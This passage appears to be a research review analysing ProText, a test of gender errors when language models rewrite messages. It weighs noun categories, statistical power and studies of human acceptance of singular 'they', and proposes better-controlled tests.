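before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Here *p* is the typical error rate, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of independent observations in the two groups.

Those numbers are uncertain because each text has four rewrites, whose results may be correlated. The 110 name texts without "he" or "she" would provide 440 independent observations if the four results for each text were uncorrelated, but only 110 if they always agreed. In general, *n* texts provide 4*n* ÷ (1 + 3ρ) observations, where ρ is the correlation between results for the same text. With a correlation of 0.5, the name texts would count as 176.

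The table below gives the gap needed in each case, assuming a typical gendering rate of 30%. For titles and kinship terms, it also assumes that half the texts lack "he" or "she", as with occupations.

| Comparison | Texts without "he" or "she" | Gap needed if the four results are independent | Gap needed if they always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles and kinship terms vs names and occupations | 130 vs 200 | 5 points | 10 points |
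| Titles and kinship terms vs occupations | 130 vs 90 | 6 points | 12 points |
| Names vs occupations | 110 vs 90 | 6 points | 13 points |
| Titles vs kinship terms | 65 vs 65 | 8 points | 16 points |

The true thresholds are probably well above the lower figures. GPT-4o and Gemini behaved similarly, so a message that leads GPT-4o to add "she" will often lead Gemini to do the same. This makes the ranking less likely to be specific to one model, but only tests on new texts could show whether it holds beyond these.

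### How much of the ranking holds up

Two checks support the low error rate for "he" and "she". It holds within each noun category, so the mix of texts can't explain it, and the samples are large enough to rule out a high rate. If a model had misgendered the protagonist in 4 of the 90 name texts with "he" or "she", the upper end of the 95% interval would be only about 11%. But the test is easy for every category except occupations, where some pronouns clash with the noun.

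The best-supported difference between noun categories is the gap between occupations on one side and titles and kinship terms on the other. It concerns gendering directly, and a different mix of nouns could explain only a few points of it. On a cautious reading, the gap would still have to exceed about 12 points to be convincing, and Kotek and colleagues don't state its size. It also depends on counting "he" for "the husband" as an error, and statistics can't settle whether that is right.

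The evidence that titles and kinship terms bring more errors than names is weaker, because so many of the names are gender-neutral. Comparing "Liam" with "Mr." and "Ava" with "Mrs." in texts without "he" or "she" would be fairer than comparing category averages, but only 25 texts with a man's name and 25 with a woman's name qualify.

It is unclear whether names or occupations bring more errors. Pooling all the texts slightly favours names, while comparing only stereotyped nouns favours occupations by several points. A real difference of five points would be too small for ProText to detect reliably. The best comparison available is between neutral names and neutral occupations, where the pronouns are balanced. It has 60 name texts and 30 occupation texts without "he" or "she", so a reliably detectable gap would have to reach 10 points if the four results for each text were independent, and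 20 if they always agreed.

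## Do nouns associated with women bring more errors than nouns associated with men?

Slightly more, in ProText, but the gap is too small to rely on. Kotek and colleagues compared male, female and neutral nouns and report three results:

- Models made more errors with gendered or stereotyped nouns, such as "Mr.", "wife" and "nurse", than with neutral ones, such as "Dr.", "partner" and "artist".
- They made slightly more errors with female nouns than with male ones.
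- When they gave a neutral noun a gender, they wrote "he" more often than "she".

The first result is expected, since "nurse" suggests a gender and "artist" barely does. According to Kotek, when the text gave no pronoun, models tended to follow the stereotype and call a nurse "she" and a doctor "he". The typical error on a noun associated with women is therefore an added "she". So a higher error rate for these nouns means that models more readily mark somebody as a woman when the text didn't, not that they misgender women more often.

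### How much weight the gap can bear

This comparison is in one way fairer than the one between noun categories, because among names and occupations, male and female nouns appear equally often with "they" or no pronoun (55 texts each). The mix of texts therefore can't cause a gap between male and female nouns in those two categories. But with so few texts, chance alone could produce a difference of about nine points, even if the four rewrites of each text were independent. Titles and kinship terms add more texts, but not enough to make a slight difference convincing.

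A real gap could also come from the word lists. ProText's female occupations include nanny, manicurist, cheerleader and ballet dancer. Its male occupations include dentist, manager, judge and scientist, jobs that many people would readily picture a woman doing. If models add a gender more often when the stereotype is stronger, the female list could bring more errors because its stereotypes are stronger on average. A better test would compare nouns with equally strong stereotypes, such as a job that people rate as 90% male and one that they rate as 90% female.

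Other research suggests that models associate some jobs strongly with women. Spillner (2024), in *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, had ChatGPT write short stories about people in given occupations. Almost all the characters in jobs associated with women were female, a much larger share than human stereotypes would predict. Results for jobs associated with men were mixed, and the stereotype was strongest in blue-collar work.

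*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that had to continue a wedding scene about "the nurse and his partner". Most continuations kept the nurse male, but some didn't. In one, the nurse has "her 6 AM shift" and turns out to be Sarah, the partner of a man called Marcus.

### How both results can be true

It may seem odd that models lean towards "he" and yet make more errors with female nouns. But the error rate measures how often a model adds any gendered pronoun, while the lean towards "he" concerns which pronoun it adds. These invented figures reproduce all three of ProText's results:

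| Kind of noun | Adds "he" | Adds "she" | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 37% | 3% | 40% |
| Female | 4% | 39% | 43% |
| Neutral | 14% | 7% | 21% |

Two mechanisms would explain such a pattern. One is an association between a noun and a gender, as with "nurse" and women. The other is a masculine default, a general tendency to assume that the protagonist is a man, which is easiest to see when the noun suggests neither gender.

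A model's default toward "he" and a noun's gender association can also act on the same noun. Suppose the default makes "he" twice as likely as "she" for "artist". If "plumber" multiplies the odds of "he" by 10, they become 20 to 1. If "nurse" multiplies the odds of "she" by 10, they become only 5 to 1, because the default favors "he". The model would then give "he" a higher probability for the plumber than "she" for the nurse. If it adds pronouns more often when one is more probable, nouns associated with men should bring more errors.

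For "nurse" to reach 20 to 1 as well, it would have to multiply the odds of "she" by 40, four times the effect of "plumber". In general, if the default odds of "he" are *r* to 1, the female association has to be *r*² times as strong as the male one to reach the same odds. So if ProText's small gap is real, either its female nouns have much stronger associations than its male ones, or the default weakens when a noun gives a clear cue.

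Default odds of about 2 to 1 in favour of the masculine are plausible. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026) modelled how two collections of fiction refer to men, women and people in general. When neutral words such as "person" took on a gender in the models' predictions, it was masculine about twice as often as feminine.

### Human readers also assume a man

People also tend to assume a character is male when the text doesn't indicate gender. *Biased inferences about gender from names* (Gardner and Brown-Schmidt, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which participants read about a character with a gender-neutral name and no gendered pronouns, and about 75% labelled the character male.

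Beliefs about how many men there are don't fully explain this. In another experiment, people estimated that 49% of bakers are women, but others who continued a story about a baker used "she" only around 30% of the time. During the 2016 US election campaign, participants gave Hillary Clinton a 50–60% chance of winning, but others who completed a sentence about the next president wrote "she" around 10% of the time and "they" around 50%.

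Gardner and Brown-Schmidt tested whether people still default to "he" when a name gives a clue to the character's gender. In their first experiment, 457 people completed short passages, such as one about Jordan, who "woke up early to walk the dog". When the character had only a surname, 82% of the responses used "he" and 8% used "she". First names made a large difference, but people still used "she" less often than the names' actual gender distribution would predict. Both the default and the name affected which pronoun people used, as in the example of the plumber and the nurse.

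The surname result may matter for ProText's neutral titles, because "Dr." and "Prof." usually come before a surname. A model that writes "he" for "Dr. Smith" may be following a convention about surnames as well as a stereotype about doctors.

A view from psychology, summarised by Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, would explain both mechanisms. It holds that people think of women specifically as women but of men as generic people. On this view, people who read "nurse" think of a woman, while people who read "artist" think of a person and then assume that person is a man. Guilbeault and Desikan's own analysis supports this only indirectly. In 12 language models, more abstract words had more masculine associations, but the correlation was weak (about −0.17 on average) and concerns concepts in general, not pronouns for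 people.

### The default depends on the task

Models can favour women when the gender is open. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *From Structured Prompts to Open Narratives*, asked six models for the opening of a story about a named character with a given job, 75 times for each of 100 occupations. At least 80% of the characters were women in 58 of the occupations, and at least 80% were men in only five. Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, studied biographies and personas for 63 occupations. Women outnumbered men in most of them, including many that men dominate in the US workforce, and the two newer models wrote about women more often than GPT-3.5 did.

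Both teams tested GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the GPT-4o model in ProText, so much of the difference in results probably comes from the task. Chen and colleagues required a full name, which forces a choice of gender that a rewrite can avoid. Their prompts also always specified a job. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) found that models strongly favoured male characters when the prompt described no attributes.

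Models also default to masculine forms when they translate. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) tested models on sentences that gave no clue to a worker's gender. When Llama 2 and TowerBase, a translation model, produced a gendered form, it was masculine about 85% of the time. TowerInstruct, a version of TowerBase trained further to follow instructions, used feminine forms about 25% of the time, so training can weaken the default without removing it.

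The stories also suggest that a model's default gender can change separately from the genders it associates with occupations. Chen and colleagues' models wrote mostly about women, but mechanics were still more likely than nurses to be men. Ranked from most female to most male, the occupations in the stories came in much the same order as in human ratings, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order) between 0.63 and 0.73.

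### Talking animals

The most direct comparison between models and people comes from stories about animals. In *Neutrality Bites*, presented at the FAccT conference on fairness in computing, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to complete a passage in up to three sentences. An animal says "I must go to the river", and the model has to say what happened when the animal arrived. The prompt doesn't specify the animal's gender.

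Finkley and colleagues varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the destination (river, farm, kitchen or store) and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. They collected 50 completions for each combination, for a total of 23,800 stories. A program then identified the pronouns that referred to the animal. They compared these stories with 1,327 completions that people had written for an earlier survey by the online magazine *The Pudding*.

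The last column of the table, calculated from their results, leaves out the animals that had no gender:

| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Masculine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
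| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 95% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |

Cats accounted for just over half of the feminine characters. But only 18.3% of the cats had a gender, and these were "he" more often than "she". The association between cats and femininity seems too weak to overcome the default, unlike the one between nurses and women.

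Finkley and colleagues argue that "neutrality bites", meaning that a model can look fair because it usually avoids gender, even though nearly all the characters it does gender are male. They suspect that developers encourage neutral wording to prevent bias, and would prefer models to spread genders more evenly. The neutral wording, which was "it" or the animal's name, didn't make nonbinary characters more visible either. Only two of the 23,800 stories used "they" for a single animal. People used "they" in about 3% of their stories, according to the University of Washington (2026), where the team works.

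The figures support the claim that neutral wording can hide an imbalance, but not that it causes one. OLMo 3 was the most neutral model and had the smallest imbalance, while Mistral Medium was the second most neutral and had the largest. Everyone in the survey wrote about the river, so the fair comparison is with the models' river stories, where 31.6% of the animals were masculine and 2.8% feminine. In those stories, the models wrote about fewer male animals than people did, but only a fifth as many female ones.

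ProText's scoring could hide the same kind of imbalance. A model that wrongly adds "he" to 10% of the texts about artists and never adds "she" has an error rate of 10%. A model that adds "he" to 10% and "she" to another 10% has an error rate of 20%, although its errors are evenly split. Researchers therefore need to report how often models add each pronoun, as well as the total error rate.

The remedy that Finkley and colleagues propose makes sense for fiction, where the model has to invent a character, but not for rewriting a message. If the message doesn't give the artist's gender, a neutral version is accurate, and adding "she" as often as "he" would only make the errors more balanced.

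### The salesman and the hunter

In some of ProText's examples, the text doesn't specify the person's gender. In one, GPT-4o changed "salesperson" to "salesman", though speakers often choose the neutral word to avoid "salesman".

Models also gave a gender to narrators, who wrote the messages in the first person. Kotek mentions rewrites that used "he" for narrators who went hunting or visited a barber. ProText's error rates exclude these cases because they cover only the protagonist. The journalistic prompt makes such cases likely, because a news report has to refer to the narrator in the third person, and Liu and colleagues found that models usually gave speakers a gender when summarising their words that way.

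Kotek attributes the use of "he" for the hunter to stereotyping, but a model that defaults to masculine pronouns would also use "he", whatever the narrator had been doing. Narrators who mention a manicure would provide a better test, because "she" would suggest stereotyping and "he" would suggest a masculine default.

*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) shows that a model can closely link a user's gender with hobbies. In one conversation, a male user discussed hobbies that people associate with women. The researchers then altered the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 to make it represent the user as male, and asked for a third-person story about the user's favourite hobby. The stories featured men who built birdhouses, carved a chessboard or made a model railway station. If models also infer gender from hobbies, that would explain why they call a narrator who goes hunting "he".

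### The florist who became "they"

Some rewrites removed a gender instead of adding one. Gemini, for example, changed "he" to "they" for a florist, a hairdresser and a graphic designer. Kotek and colleagues never saw this when the pronoun matched the stereotype, as with "he" for a plumber or "she" for a nurse. This fits the idea of competing associations, in which "florist" suggests a woman, "he" indicates a man, and "they" avoids the conflict.

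However, the pattern could easily be a coincidence. Of the 90 occupation texts with "he" or "she", the pronoun matches the stereotype in only 20. If models changed pronouns to "they" at random among these texts, three cases would all fall in the other 70 texts 47% of the time (0.78³). Bringing that probability below 5% would take about 12 independent cases, all in those 70 texts, and Kotek and colleagues give only three examples.

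The graphic designer also fits the explanation less well than the florist. ProText treats the job as neutral, so there is no association with women for "he" to conflict with, and a masculine default should have made "he" easy to keep. Gemini's version calls the designer "this person" and then mentions "their portfolio", so the "their" may simply have followed from the choice of noun. (The neutral label is itself an assumption, because the studies of how people rate occupations didn't cover this one.)

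Two of the three changes involve female nouns, so counting all three as errors, as the exact-match rule does, would slightly widen the gap in error rates between female and male nouns.

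## Do titles and kinship terms mislead through stereotype or through meaning?

A model that writes "he" for a husband may be relying on the word's meaning, since "husband" means a married man. "Plumber" only suggests a man, so a model that writes "he" for a plumber must be relying on a stereotype. This difference alone could explain why titles and kinship terms led to more errors than occupations.

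Kotek and colleagues describe the pattern mainly as stereotyping. They report that when models added "he" or "she" to texts with gendered nouns, the additions came "exclusively following stereotypical male/female associations". This is good evidence of stereotyping for occupations, since the word "nurse" doesn't specify a gender. But it isn't evidence either way for "husband" and "Mr.", because the stereotype and the meaning lead to the same pronoun.

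The error rates also rise with the strength of a noun's link to gender, which Kotek ranks from occupations (weakest) through names to titles and kinship terms (strongest). If a model adds a pronoun more readily when the person's gender seems more certain, it will make the most errors with "husband" and "Mrs." even if it treats every kind of noun the same way.

### "He" for a husband, "she" for Mrs. Thompson

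When a message mentions "the husband" without a pronoun and the model adds "he", the word's meaning is enough to explain the choice, without any stereotype about husbands. This is also the case where "he" is least clearly an error.

Still, meaning explains only why the model adds "he" rather than "she", not why it adds a gendered pronoun at all. One ProText writer was about to get married and looked forward to calling Joselyn "my wife". GPT-4o reported that a local resident had announced "their engagement to Joselyn". Gemini described a present for someone's husband as "a special gift for their husband". Both phrases read naturally with "their", so neither needs a gendered pronoun.

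Mrs. Thompson is a harder case for the meaning explanation, because the text used "they" and GPT-4o wrote "she". "Mrs." is a title for a woman, but getting from the title to the pronoun also requires the assumption that women go by "she". That is true of nearly everyone with the title, so it is a much safer assumption than that a nurse is a woman. But it is still a generalisation about people, as a stereotype is, and here it led GPT-4o to replace the pronoun that the writer had chosen.

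Comparing how often models change "they" for a wife and for a nurse could help separate the effects of meaning and stereotype. If models change it far more often for the wife, the gender in the word's meaning matters. If the rates are similar, models are probably replacing "they" regardless of the noun before it. ProText contains both kinds of text, but Kotek and colleagues discuss the texts with "they" together with those that have no pronoun, so their account doesn't show which explanation is right.

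### "Spouse", "sibling" and "Dr."

Every gendered kinship term on ProText's list has a neutral counterpart that can serve as a control, such as "spouse" for "husband" and "wife". Among titles, "Mx." and "Dr." are the neutral controls for "Mr." and "Mrs.".

Kinship terms may lead to errors because the nouns themselves are gendered, or because people write about their families in a way that invites pronouns. "Spouse" should produce about as many errors as "husband" if the subject matter is the cause, and far fewer if the cause is the noun's gender.

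Neutral nouns produced fewer errors than gendered ones, which suggests that the errors come from the noun rather than the subject matter. However, Kotek and colleagues pool "spouse" and "Dr." with names like "Leslie" and occupations like "artist", and give no separate rates for neutral titles or neutral kinship terms. A fall in errors from "husband" to "spouse" also wouldn't show that meaning is the cause, because stereotypes predict a fall from "nurse" to "artist" too. If meaning matters, the fall should be larger for kinship terms than for occupations.

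"Mx." is a cleaner control than "Dr.", which may make readers picture a man. People use "Mx." to avoid stating a gender, so a model that adds "he" to a text about "Mx. Lee" can't be relying on the title's meaning or on a stereotype about people who use it.

When a writer mentioned "Regina's spouse" and said that Regina would be "super happy to see him", Gemini's humorous version changed "spouse" to "husband". Kotek and colleagues list this as a case of gendering a neutral noun, alongside a change from "salesperson" to "salesman". But unlike the change to "salesman", this one follows from the meaning of the words, because the writer's "him" had already shown that the spouse was male.

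### Why "my sister ... they" sounds wrong to many people

English speakers disagree about singular "they", and whether they accept it depends in large part on the noun it refers to. Most accept a sentence like "Everyone should turn off their computer when they leave", where the pronoun doesn't pick out a particular person. Fewer accept "they" for a specific individual, and fewer still if the noun specifies that individual's gender.

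Camilliere, Izes and colleagues, in *They is Changing*, set out a grammatical explanation that the linguist Bronwyn Bjorkman proposed in 2017. Bjorkman distinguishes two groups of speakers:

- **Non-innovative speakers** reject "The professor said that they cancelled the exam" if "they" means the professor. Their grammar requires them to mark a specific person as masculine or feminine.
- **Innovative speakers** accept that sentence, because for them this marking is usually optional.

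On Bjorkman's account, both groups of speakers reject "My sister went to the store because they needed apples" because "sister" is overtly marked for gender and "they" is grammatically incompatible with that marking. The same goes for names strongly linked to one gender, such as "Sophia". Bjorkman based this on speakers' intuitions about example sentences. Konnelly and Cowper later added a third group, "super-innovative" speakers, for whom gender marking is always optional and who therefore accept "my sister ... they".

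If Bjorkman is right, most English speakers would hear a mistake in a text that calls Mrs. Thompson "they". A model that rewrites the text in a journalistic style might change "they" to "she" just as it would fix a misspelling. The change could still misgender Mrs. Thompson, who may well go by "they". But it would come from the gender in "Mrs." and wouldn't require a stereotype about how women behave.

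Camilliere and colleagues tested these claims with 148 American native speakers. The participants read sentences such as "My sister said that they would be coming late to dinner" and rated how naturally "they" referred to the sister, from 1 (not naturally at all) to 7 (very naturally). The researchers then used a clustering algorithm to group people who gave similar ratings. Of the 26 statistical criteria for choosing the number of groups, 13 favoured three, and no other number had more than three in its favour. The groups matched the three that Konnelly and Cowper had described. Counting an average rating above the midpoint as acceptance, they judged "they" as follows:

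| What "they" refers to | Non-innovative (43 people) | Innovative (89 people) | Super-innovative (16 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The dentists", "every dentist" | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| "The dentist", "my friend" | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| "Taylor", "Sophia" | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| "The actress", "my sister" | Reject | Reject | Accept |

The two groups that rejected "my sister ... they" made up 89% of the participants. Much of the text that models learn from is older than this study, and Conrod (2019) found in *Pronouns Raising and Emerging* that older people rate singular "they" lower. So models have probably seen very few sentences in which "they" refers to somebody's sister or to a "Mrs.".

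In the ratings, the innovative group accepted "they" for "the dentist" but not for "the actress". Both nouns are occupations, so the difference came from gender in the word's meaning (lexical gender), not from the kind of noun. ProText can't separate these two factors because its titles and kinship terms often have lexical gender, while its list of occupations has no words like "actress". What looks like an effect of noun category in ProText could therefore be an effect of lexical gender.

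### Closeness matters as well

Camilliere and colleagues also found that people rated "they" lower when it referred to someone close to the speaker. Ratings were lower for "my friend" than for "the dentist", and lower for "my sister" than for "the actress". This effect was about a third as large as the effect of gender (0.37 against 1.09 in their statistical model), and the two effects were additive.

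Their explanation assumes that speakers usually give as much relevant information as they can. "She" conveys more than "they", so a speaker who chooses "they" seems not to know the person's gender or not to find it relevant. Either is plausible when the person is described as a dentist but odd when the person is described as a sister. They quote someone whose parents easily followed "they" for nonbinary friends but became confused when it referred to that person's nonbinary spouse.

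This makes "spouse" and "sibling" imperfect controls, because they leave gender open but imply closeness. If models have learned the same habit from human writing, they should replace "they" more often for "my spouse" than for "the artist", although neither noun specifies a gender. Some of the errors with kinship terms would then come from closeness rather than from stereotype or lexical gender. Closeness can't explain the errors with titles, though, since the writer who called Mr. Jackson "they" had only just met him.

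### Do models and people find the same nouns difficult?

Conrod's study is the largest of these, with usable responses from 754 native speakers. They rated pairs of sentences from 1 (very unnatural) to 7 (very natural). From highest to lowest, the ratings for "they" fell into this order:

1. Generic descriptions, as in "The ideal barista is very attentive. They will always make drinks carefully and quickly." These scored close to the maximum.
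2. Neutral names such as Hayden, masculine names such as Mark, and phrases such as "every dog owner". The differences between these three were not statistically significant.
3. Feminine names such as Sarah.

Bjorkman's account predicts the low rating for Sarah, but it also predicts a lower rating for Mark than for Hayden, and there was no clear difference between those two. Some of the gap between masculine and feminine names could come from the sentences rather than the names, because Conrod wrote a different sentence for each type of name. Mark's included "usually have a spare dollar to give to a good cause", while Sarah's included "can't try a new sport without getting injured".

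The human ratings and the models' errors agree at the extremes. People readily accept "they" for a dentist, and models made the fewest errors on occupations in ProText. Most people reject "they" for a sister, and kinship terms were among the nouns with the most errors. Names fit this pattern less well. The innovative group of participants in Camilliere and colleagues' study rejected "they" even for Taylor, a name with no clear gender, but models made relatively few errors on ProText's neutral nouns, at least half of which were names in the relevant texts. Neither study of human judgements paired "they" with a title, so the comparison for "Mr." and "Mrs." relies on their similarity to words like "actress" and "sister".

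These ratings are relevant only to texts that contain "they". A sentence about a husband with no pronoun is grammatical for all speakers, so a model that adds "he" to it isn't correcting an error. The linguistic evidence therefore strengthens the meaning explanation for "Mrs. Thompson" but doesn't affect it for "husband".

### A difference of kind or of degree?

In human readers, stereotype and meaning seem to have similar effects of different strengths. *Brain potentials reflect violations of gender stereotypes* (*Memory & Cognition*, 1997) recorded the brain activity of 28 people as they read sentences with reflexive pronouns, such as "himself". Each pronoun referred to a noun that was male or female either by definition or by stereotype. Mismatches of both kinds produced a large positive wave, which was larger when the pronoun contradicted a definition. The response to a broken stereotype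 persisted even when readers judged the sentence acceptable.

Language models may also treat stereotype and meaning alike. They learn which words tend to occur together, and "he" follows "husband" almost always and "plumber" only most of the time. A model could produce ProText's ranking from this difference alone, without representing "male" as part of the meaning of "husband". It would then be unclear whether lexical gender has any effect beyond that of a very strong association.

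Names such as "Ava" could help to separate stereotype from meaning, because only custom ties them to women. "Wife" should lead to clearly more errors than "Ava" if meaning has an effect of its own, but only slightly more if the strength of the association is all that matters. ProText found fewer errors overall for names than for kinship terms, but this is weak evidence for an effect of meaning, because its many neutral names lower the average for names.

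### Which cues do people use?

Cao and Daumé tried to measure separately how much people rely on different signs of gender. They took passages from Wikipedia that contained a pronoun and two names, and asked crowdworkers which of the two people the pronoun meant. They then hid up to four kinds of cue:

- They replaced gendered pronouns with "they", "xey" or "ze".
- They replaced names with random ones that had only an initial and a surname, such as "M. Booth".
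- They replaced gendered nouns with neutral ones, such as "sister" with "sibling".
- They deleted terms of address such as "Mrs."

One set of trials started from the original passage and removed one cue at a time: pronouns, names, gendered nouns or terms of address. Another started with all four hidden and put cues back. Replacing the pronouns reduced accuracy most, and names were the next most important cue. Removing gendered nouns or terms of address had no significant effect. The workers' confidence in their answers followed the same pattern. So did the accuracy of five systems that resolve pronouns, although the systems did worse than people throughout.

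Cao and Daumé's experiment provides very little evidence about "Mr." and "Mrs.", because only 3% of its passages contained a term of address. Even if every reader had gone from right to wrong in those passages, deleting the titles would have lowered overall accuracy by just three percentage points. The result is therefore only weak evidence against ProText, where the words that mattered least to these readers led to the most errors.

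The result for gendered nouns is stronger evidence, since 49% of the passages contained one. However, every passage also contained names. In a passage about Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt, the younger sister of Lyndon B. Johnson, a reader without the word "sister" can still infer her gender from "Rebekah". A ProText message about "the husband" may not include a name, so the reader has to rely more on the noun.

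Cao and Daumé conclude that social stereotypes play the largest part in how people resolve pronouns. They reason that readers did much better with "he" and "she" than without them, and that only stereotypes could make those pronouns informative when names, nouns and titles were all hidden. Restoring the names or the gendered nouns then made no significant difference. This is some evidence that expectations alone can guide readers, but their readers were given a gendered pronoun and had to find the right person, whereas a model rewriting a message is given the person and has to choose the pronoun, so a word that contributes little to the first task may still largely determine the second.

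They also found that once the pronouns were neutral, hiding the other three cues as well made essentially no difference to accuracy. A name or a title helps a reader find the right person only if there is a "he" or "she" to match it with. It is less clear whom "they" refers to, which may explain a different kind of error in ProText.

### How Mr. Jackson became the Jacksons

Gemini may have turned Mr. Jackson, whom the writer called "they", into "the Jacksons" because "Mr." is masculine. For most speakers, a masculine title clashes with "they", and inventing a family removes the clash as well as changing "they" to "he" would.

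Kotek and colleagues' other two examples make this less likely. In one, the roofer became "these guys". In the other, a writer's complaint that "they are not the best journalist" became a joke about "these 'journalists'". Neither "roofer" nor "journalist" has lexical gender, so there was no clash to remove. The roofer might have been a firm, but "the best journalist" can only be one person.

A simpler explanation is that "they" is ambiguous. *Experiment 4*, a dissertation chapter on how listeners process singular "they", points out that most sentences with the pronoun allow a plural reading. For example, "they're worrying" could describe one person or several, although a phrase like "their free leg" can only refer to one person. All three plural misreadings in ProText also came from Gemini's humorous rewrites, where exaggeration is part of the task.

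People's resistance to singular "they" seems to come from gender rather than number. *Abolishing Gender on D* (Conrod, 2022) argues this by noting that people who reject "they" for a specific person still accept "Every student should do their homework", where "student" is also singular. So changing "Mrs. Thompson ... they" to "she" and turning one journalist into several both discard the writer's singular "they", but the first resolves a conflict over gender, while the second misreads the number. ProText's rule catches only the first, because a plural "they" counts as a neutral pronoun.

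Stating a person's pronouns may help people read "they" as singular. *Gender Competition in the Production of Nonbinary 'They'* describes earlier research in which people did so more often after an explicit introduction such as "Alex uses they/them pronouns". In the study's own experiments, college students learned the pronouns of five cartoon characters and then told stories about them. The students still made gender errors on about 9% of trials with Alex, who went by "they". The name is neutral, and the stories gave Alex no title or kinship term, so lexical gender can't explain those errors. Singular "they" is less familiar than "he" and "she".

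Professional writers also avoid "they" to some extent. The same paper describes an analysis of 27 published articles about nonbinary people. The writers used "they" for nonbinary people less often than "he" or "she" for others, and used names or descriptions more often. GPT-4o did something similar when it repeated "Mrs. Thompson" in place of a later "they". A model that closely imitates journalism may therefore drop some instances of "they", and ProText counts these omissions as passes.

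### How to tell the two explanations apart

A test would have to keep the text fixed and change only the noun, as Cao and Daumé did when they replaced "sister" with "sibling". It would also need nouns that separate lexical gender from the kind of noun and from the strength of the association. "Stewardess" is an occupation with lexical gender, "nanny" is one without it, and people could rate how strongly they associate each with women. Changing the details around the noun would show whether stereotypes about behaviour matter. The two explanations predict different results:

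| Texts to compare | If meaning matters most | If stereotypes matter most |
|---|---|---|
| "The stewardess" and "the nanny", if people associate both with women about equally | More added "she" for the stewardess | About the same for both |
| "The husband" baking a cake and "the husband" fixing a car | "He" about equally often | "He" more often with the car |
| "My sibling" baking a cake and "my sibling" fixing a car | No difference between the two | More "she" with the cake, more "he" with the car |

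Each text should appear once with no pronoun and once with "they". The version without a pronoun measures how often models infer "he" or "she" from the noun, and the version with "they" measures how often models write "he" or "she" despite the writer's choice. Texts that call an artist or a Mx. Lee "they" would provide a baseline, because any gender a model adds there must come from something other than the noun's meaning. A third version could state that the person goes by "they". If models then stopped writing "she" for Mrs. Thompson, the models had probably been treating "they" as a mistake.

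Because each text would serve as its own comparison, such a test could detect smaller differences than ProText can. If *n* is the number of texts and *d* is the share of them that pass with one noun but fail with the other, the two error rates have to differ by about

1.96 × √(*d*/*n*)

before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 200 texts, of which a quarter change their verdict when the noun changes, a difference of about seven percentage points would be enough.

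## Why do occupations fare better, and do they still do so elsewhere?

Kotek and colleagues suspect that models made the fewest errors with occupations in ProText because developers have already worked on them. The best-known tests for gender bias use occupations, so developers had a reason to reduce bias there, but the improvement may not have spread to names, titles and kinship terms. Outsiders can't see enough of the companies' training to check this. Other research supports part of the idea, since models that revise a word like "fireman" mostly choose a neutral one. But models still link jobs with genders in several other tests, so they may do better with occupations only in tasks like ProText's.

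In the paper, the team writes only that "some mitigations may exist" for certain nouns. On her blog, Kotek writes more firmly that the mitigations "are narrow, and they don't generalize". She also concedes that the ranking may simply follow how strongly each noun is associated with a gender, an explanation that would require no special training on occupations.

Error rates were low for all four noun categories when the text called the person "he" or "she". Kotek and colleagues see this as another sign of mitigation. But a pattern shared by all four categories can't show that developers treated occupations differently. It may not reflect any mitigation, because a model can keep "she" by copying it from the source.

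### How WinoBias and Winogender work

Two research teams published these tests in 2018. Both use short sentences with two people and a pronoun, and the model has to work out which person the pronoun refers to.

WinoBias uses pairs of occupations with opposite stereotypes. In Kotek's example, "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with patients", "she" must be the physician, because physicians have patients. A model that relies on stereotypes will choose the secretary. If "he" replaces "she", the answer is still the physician, but now the stereotype leads to the right answer. Researchers measure bias by comparing the two versions:

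bias = accuracy when the stereotype helps − accuracy when it misleads

A model that scores 95% and 75% has a gap of 20 percentage points, while one that scores 60% on both has no gap but makes more errors.

Winogender pairs an occupation with another participant, such as a customer. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) uses WinoPron, a revised version with 360 sentence templates. In one template, a mechanic calls to tell a customer that "she" has completed the repair, so "she" refers to the mechanic. In its partner, the mechanic tells the customer that "her" car will be ready in the morning, so "her" refers to the customer.

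Training a model to follow the sense of the sentence could raise its score on these tests. It wouldn't stop the model from calling ProText's social worker "she", because the message uses no pronoun for the social worker and the model has to decide whether to write one.

Another approach is to train a model on text with as many male nurses as female ones, which weakens the association between nursing and women. But the model might still add pronouns just as often and only divide them more evenly between "he" and "she". In ProText, the pronouns that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash added for nurses and doctors followed the stereotypes.

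The most direct way to lower the error rate in ProText is to teach a model to leave gender out when the source does. Neither WinoBias nor Winogender measures whether a model does this. If training explains why occupations did better, it probably involved more than practice on these two tests.

### The problem of familiar tests

By 2023, there was also a risk that models had seen the test sentences during training and might score well only because they remembered the answers. Kotek, Dockum and Sun therefore wrote new sentences for *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023), such as "The doctor called the nurse because she was late". Either person could be late, so a careful reader would answer that the sentence is ambiguous. The researchers recorded how often models gave that answer, which person they chose when they didn't, and how they explained the choice.

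The four models tested made biased assumptions about men and women, and these were closer to people's beliefs about jobs than to the facts. Many of the models' explanations were also factually wrong, so a model's account of why it chose the nurse, for example, is unreliable.

WinoBias was about five years old by then. If developers had used it to reduce bias, the benefit hadn't carried over to similar sentences that had no correct answer. If a remedy explains the ProText results from April 2025, it would have to be newer than those four models, specific to GPT-4o and Gemini, or effective when models rewrite text but not when they interpret pronouns.

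### What evidence would look like

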